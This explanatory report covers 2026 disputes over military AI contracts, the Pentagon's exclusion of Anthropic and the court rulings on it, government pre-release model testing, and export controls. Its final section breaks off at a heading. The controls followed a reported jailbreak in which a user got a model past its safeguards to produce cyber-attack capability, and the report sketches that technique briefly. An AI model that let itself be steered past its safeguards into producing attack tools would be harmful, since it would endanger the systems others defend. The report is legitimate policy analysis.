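OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps control of its filters, and won't supply a version without safety training. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This is right for a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio. The argument is less convincing for a ground system that uses a cloud model to pick targets and then sends the list to a weapon. In that case the contract's wording matters again, as does whether the filters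 would detect this use.

How far the Pentagon accepts those filters is in dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released by the government contained a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft and that the company rejected the wording. The denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and nothing on the document marks it as a draft. Even if it was a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted the clause.

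The amended contract of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but it had not yet received those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison means little. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. To do so, it would have to learn of the breach and be willing to withdraw a tool the military might be using in combat.

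### Britain and France

Britain's Ministry of Defence has bought software that connects commanders to their data and to AI models. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for planning and targeting, and said the two would look for opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. In return, Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make London its European headquarters for defence. Around the end of the year, the ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. The ministry thus used a defence purchase to attract jobs and offices, which the Pentagon does not need to do with American companies. But the software belongs to an American firm, and the best models it can connect to probably do too.

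In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French model maker. It sets the terms on which all the armed services, and public research bodies such as the atomic energy commission and the aerospace laboratory ONERA, can order Mistral's models, software and support. The ministry's own AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. This gives France a kind of control that neither Britain nor the Pentagon gets from a model in a supplier's cloud, though France accepts weaker models in exchange. It also removes the technical safeguards that OpenAI relies on. Mistral could object under the contract if it disliked how the army used a model, but it might never learn of that use.

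### Who depends on whom?

The Pentagon has tested how hard it is to change AI supplier. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September 2026 that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's work had moved months earlier. Seven months is quick for a department that can take a decade to replace a vehicle. Michael said that soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had led the change and had reason to defend it. An appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

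Those seven months also fell in a year when the United States was at war with Iran. The Intercept, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American forces kept using Claude in the bombardment, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had banned it. Michael admitted that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, since any company can fall behind. To prevent a repeat, Hegseth's memorandum requires modular systems, in which another supplier can replace a part without the main contractor's help. This makes the model easier to replace, but it does less to reduce dependence on Palantir, which kept supplying Maven throughout. Palantir's software would be much harder to remove because the data and daily routines are built around it.

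The model makers hardly depend on the Pentagon for income. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $10 billion when it won its award, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, it would have supplied $100 million a year, about 1 per cent of that revenue. It committed $2 million at signing, less than OpenAI took in every two hours. Palantir, by contrast, got more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments. A company in OpenAI's position can afford to lose the contract, so the Pentagon's power over it must come from something other than the money it pays.

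## What happens when a company refuses the military's terms?

The Pentagon's contracts are too small for the threat of losing them to sway a frontier AI company. When Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause in February 2026, officials could simply have bought from another company. President Trump and Hegseth went much further, and one of their measures affected business unrelated to the military. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

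### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

The fullest account of how Anthropic's relationship with American defence and intelligence agencies broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk in it before March 2026. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, the company's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding.

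In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous attacks and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. His main worry about surveillance was the law, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that legislators had not thought of. He also worried that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

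According to Lin, the two restrictions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, and Anthropic could not read the prompts or enforce its usage policy through the software.

Michael had two more specific complaints. He later declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, since there would otherwise have been no exception, but Michael took the offer as a demand for a role in approving operations. An officer in the middle of a battle would dislike having to make that call. Michael also objected that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the dispute reached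 a crisis that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### From the ultimatum to the removal order

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

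Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but agencies such as the Pentagon would get six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the American military could do business with the company.

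The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with suppliers. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates this order to 6 March.) The Pentagon missed the deadline, which was 1 September counting from 5 March. About a tenth of its classified work on Anthropic's models had still not moved on 10 September.

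### What each measure requires in law

The news coverage often treated all this as one "blacklisting". In court it came apart into five measures with very different legal support.

The government needs little justification to end a contract. Federal contracts usually let it terminate them for its own convenience and pay for the work done, and Anthropic never argued that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. It is less clear whether the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a litigation database, reports that the Pentagon cancelled them in March. But the government later argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

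A supply chain risk designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 is a tool against spies and saboteurs. Congress passed the original version after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. To use the law, the defence secretary must

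- consult procurement officials,
- find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and
- explain to committees of Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not do.

The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The statute doesn't require officials to warn the supplier first, presumably because Congress was thinking of hostile foreigners.

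The other supply chain law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Heads of other agencies can use it too, and it defines supply chain risk more broadly. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. The agency head must make the same written finding about necessity and milder measures. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply beforehand, but the agency head can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. An exclusion can stop the agency from buying from the supplier and other contractors from using the supplier in their work for that agency.

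Hegseth used both laws. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco to challenge everything else.

Neither law lets a president order every federal agency to stop using a supplier, and Trump cited no statute in his post. The usual way to exclude a company from federal business is debarment, which involves notice and some kind of hearing. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had even less legal basis. Government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorised it, though at a hearing in March they had refused to accept a court order against it.

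### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures at issue in her case. On 27 August she gave summary judgment, a final ruling made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing.

Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a radical left company. Michael made a similar point more soberly in his memorandum, which was the only official analysis behind the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

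The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had tolerated the two restrictions for two years while praising the product. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms. If so, Anthropic would not have removed the supposed danger by accepting the clause on 27 February.

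The government's account of that danger changed during the case. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and he repeated this in a sworn declaration on 17 March. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is a fixed file, which it can't reach, alter or shut down once the customer has it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before they install it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. By the summer the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but it still did not trust the company.

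Lin held that this was not enough under § 3252, because a saboteur works in secret, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued about them for months. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped its own safeguards. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

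Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no constitutional authority to issue such an order. She objected instead to the government-wide ban's motive and the lack of a hearing, so a court might uphold a similar order from a future president who had a better reason and held a hearing first. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change supplier, and Lin allowed the Pentagon to do so, but it doesn't explain why the agency that oversees housing finance also had to stop using Claude.

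### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion two to one (192 F.4th 537).

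Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains limits into the model, and those limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

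This theory differs from the kill-switch argument, which the government had given up in San Francisco. Under this theory, Claude could fail the Pentagon because of how Anthropic had trained it, even if Anthropic did nothing further to it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas had suggested at the May hearing setting aside the idea of a real-time kill switch, since the model would still be unpredictable.

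The evidence for the theory looks thinner in Lin's account. One of the refusals was probably the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. That version has different safeguards from Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record suggests that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop any part of the overseas operation.

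The wording of the 2018 Act gives Katsas more room than Lin had. The Act covers "any person", so Anthropic need not be an "adversary", and a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks could be said to "manipulate" its design so as to "deny" a function. But that phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read the last item in a list as similar to the others. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind.

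The theory could also apply to other AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box", which is true of every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. If opacity and trained-in refusals together make a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier it lost confidence in. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued more narrowly at the hearing that Anthropic had become hostile and might add new red lines later.

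Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she had no need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. (Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a reason to agree with the majority, and the summary has almost certainly lost a "not".)

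### Where the two rulings conflict

The two rulings are hard to reconcile on why the government acted, though they can both be right about the supply chain laws because each judged an exclusion under a different statute.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's answer to the retaliation claim. He accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas read even Hegseth's angry post as mainly a complaint about that refusal.

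His timeline explains why the break came at the end of February. It explains less convincingly why the Pentagon chose this remedy instead of simply changing supplier, and Michael's memorandum included Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk. Still, Katsas was judging only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which is a fairly natural result of a failed negotiation. Lin was also judging the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' private dealings, and a contract dispute hardly explains either.

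Lin and Katsas also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Lin held that without a real emergency, the government must show a company the case against it and hear its reply before acting. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier that gave similar protection to the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. Katsas was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. Anthropic received the full determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after it took effect.

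### What is in force

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case "en banc", meaning before all its active judges instead of a panel of three. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely grant such petitions.

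| Measure | Legal basis | What the courts did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Pentagon contracts with Anthropic | Ordinary contract powers | Nobody challenged the power | The Pentagon may do it |
| Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force; rehearing petition pending |
| Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin struck it down | Not in force |
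| Ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic | No statute cited | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out | Not in force |
| Barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down | Not in force |

A company that makes both fighter jets and airliners can therefore use Claude on the airliners but not on the jets. Civilian agencies may buy Claude but do not have to. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind the courts in California. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, may still have to choose between the two accounts. The June order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models was a separate matter, based on export law.

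### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened on 24 February to compel Anthropic to work for the Pentagon under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that military orders would not wait behind civilian ones. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government pays for what it orders. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

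The simplest order would have been for the existing Claude Gov without the two restrictions. Those restrictions were only contract terms, so Anthropic would not have had to change the model. It could still have resisted, because the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and a usage policy looks like such a term. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for military customers and so had no regular terms to defend.

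An order to train a different model that would not refuse military tasks would be harder to justify, because the same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic's lawyers would argue that a Claude with other values is a new product, while the government's lawyers would point out that Anthropic already makes a special version for national security customers. The statute is broader than the rules and covers anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work. In March 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had never sold. General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the order did not test how far a president can compel an unwilling company.

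Anthropic could also object on free speech grounds. It trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles, and could argue that an order to instil different ones would force it to express views it rejects. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. The government would answer that it was buying a tool, much as it might order a truck without a speed limiter. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both dealt with Anthropic's public advocacy and did not have to decide whether training a model is speech.

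Even a lawful order might produce a bad model. Researchers can resign, and the ones who stay may do the minimum. The Pentagon would then be relying in combat on a model from a company it had accused of being likely to tamper with models.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat, but Lin used it as evidence against the government. She reasoned that invoking the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. She somewhat overstated the contradiction, because governments often need a product and distrust the company that makes it, which is why they worry about strategic firms. But a defence secretary who seriously expected sabotage would hardly have wanted to force more of Anthropic's software into his own systems.

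### What it cost Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The losses in Lin's ruling are much smaller. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, many with the aim of ending it.

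The larger figures are Anthropic's own forecasts. It estimated that if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The full set was in effect for only 23 days, from 3 March until Lin suspended most of it, so nobody can check the estimate against actual losses. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin reasonably gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. But the growth does suggest that the exclusion from Pentagon work, which stayed in force throughout, did not by itself cripple the company.

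Parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic back. In April the company offered a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the NSA began deploying Mythos around that time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems six weeks earlier.

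Contractors have had less flexibility. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know how the rules applied to products that already contained work done with Claude. The associations were supporting Anthropic and gave no totals, but the uncertainty about existing products is a real problem. A programmer may have used Claude to write part of a program that the company sells to both an airline and the air force, and the company may have no record of which lines Claude wrote.

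The September ruling made contractors more cautious. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. Blank Rome lawyers advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion still in force doesn't require this, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of it went into a Pentagon job. Each contractor that does so carries out part of the boycott that Hegseth had no legal power to order.

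## Can a government test a new model and hold back its release?

Governments want to test new models before the public gets them, and sometimes to delay their release. Britain and the United States test new models with the developers' consent. In June 2026 the US government went further, forcing two Anthropic models off the market and asking OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

### Testing by consent

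Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science and technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The two governments announced them around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test models before release. Neither institute received legal power to demand a model.

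CAISI works under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not cover every frontier company. Many of the other leading developers began offering their models to CAISI in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. AISI depends on similar arrangements.

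The testers normally access a model through the company's servers. Some companies give them a version with fewer safeguards, so they can see what the model does when it doesn't refuse. They rarely get the model's weights, and the company largely decides how long the testing lasts.

In December 2024 the two institutes reported on a joint test of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The American team gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges, such as breaking into a system or recovering a hidden message. It solved 18 of them (45 per cent), while the best older model in the comparison solved 14 (35 per cent). The gap was small, but o1 solved several cryptography problems that none of the others could. The testers had limited time, so a hacker with more time might have got more out of the same model. OpenAI had launched o1 about two weeks before the report came out,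 so any influence the test had on the launch happened out of public view.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House began work on an order about such models, but Trump pulled a draft on 21 May, reportedly because he worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On 2 June he signed a version that asked for 30 days.

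The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's hacking abilities, and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting other officials. Each one becomes a "covered frontier model".
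3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems.
5. The developer releases the model to the public. The order sets no date or condition for this.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before it is released publicly, so the government could see it much more than 30 days before the public does. The partners are meant to be organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Another part of the order asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

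This section of the order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would need a statute and the order invokes none.

A company that declines to take part can still be given the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so an unwilling company would probably get the label only after releasing the model. The label has no direct legal effect under the order, though other officials would learn from it which company to worry about.

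The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps, including developers that refuse to join and reviews that are too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of model details and vulnerabilities would attract spies.

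### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. They finished on time, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House did not publish the framework. On 4 August officials showed it to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so the companies have mostly had to rely on memory.

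Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, cited in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Several offices take part in the 30-day review. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

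The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. One source summarised the government's approach as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

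Open-weight models are exempt, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the companies they were considering including such models. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model after someone finds a flaw. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions, arguing that open models strengthen cyber defence and competition. That may be a good reason not to block open models, but it doesn't explain why the government shouldn't test them.

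More than 25 groups from the left and right, which otherwise disagree about regulation, asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the meetings, and the groups argued that this favours the biggest companies. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would allow a company to share a model with a foreign government. The answer matters to Britain because AISI needs early access to American models to do its job.

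Officials have a sensible reason to keep the benchmark secret. Tech Policy Press notes that a hostile state could use a published test to work out which attacks the American government can detect. But they could hide the test questions and scores and still publish the procedure, which would not help a hacker. A start-up that wants to submit a model needs to know whom to call, how long the review takes and who will see its code.

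### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government turned to a compulsory measure and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one named company immediately, without publishing a rule. Commerce has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one instead required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

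Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a user could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. Officials, he said, asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the partner was apparently Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

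Anthropic described a much less serious problem. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Both sides agreed that there was a jailbreak but disagreed about whether it mattered. Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate, since it has a stake in Anthropic. But the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the time it acted, which makes the government's certainty hard to assess.

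The government and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together with private firms and Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist. Testing couldn't settle the June dispute because nobody had agreed in advance how serious a flaw must be to keep a model off the market. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no frontier company could release any model.

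The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no quick way to identify them. A Brazilian student in Boston counted as foreign but an American in Berlin did not, and an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. Many customers were companies that gave the model to their whole staff or built it into products for other people. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company presumably needed to repair the safeguards.

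In a charitable reading published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, officials may have wanted to stop a dangerous release and found that only export law let them act immediately. The focus on foreigners would then be accidental. That is plausible, since an official worried about hackers would want to stop American ones too. Others suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

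On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, pointed out that the shutdown had also taken the models away from people who used them to defend computer systems.

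### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

The licence requirement made legal sense only if Anthropic was exporting something when it let a foreigner use Claude. American export rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and also when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export".

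Export controls suit model weights fairly well, because anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration put some weights under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who type questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's servers.

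Commerce had long treated this kind of remote use as a service. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that giving someone access to cloud software was not an export if they didn't transfer the software or its source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

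The government's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code that people can hardly read. An expert can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chat window one.

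Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers could be technology. If a user asks for a working attack on a power station's software and the model writes one, the company may have handed over information that export law controls. This argument is more convincing, but it would justify blocking only particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

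The breadth of the ban was also a problem. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns the risk of goods reaching military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, but Commerce used it to require a licence for Canadians. The other, from a 2018 statute, allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. It has no such list of countries and gives the government a better argument, but it still applies to exports, so Commerce would need to show that an export took place.

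Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal a week later left a court little practical reason to decide the question. Any other American AI company could therefore receive a similar letter without knowing whether it was lawful.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

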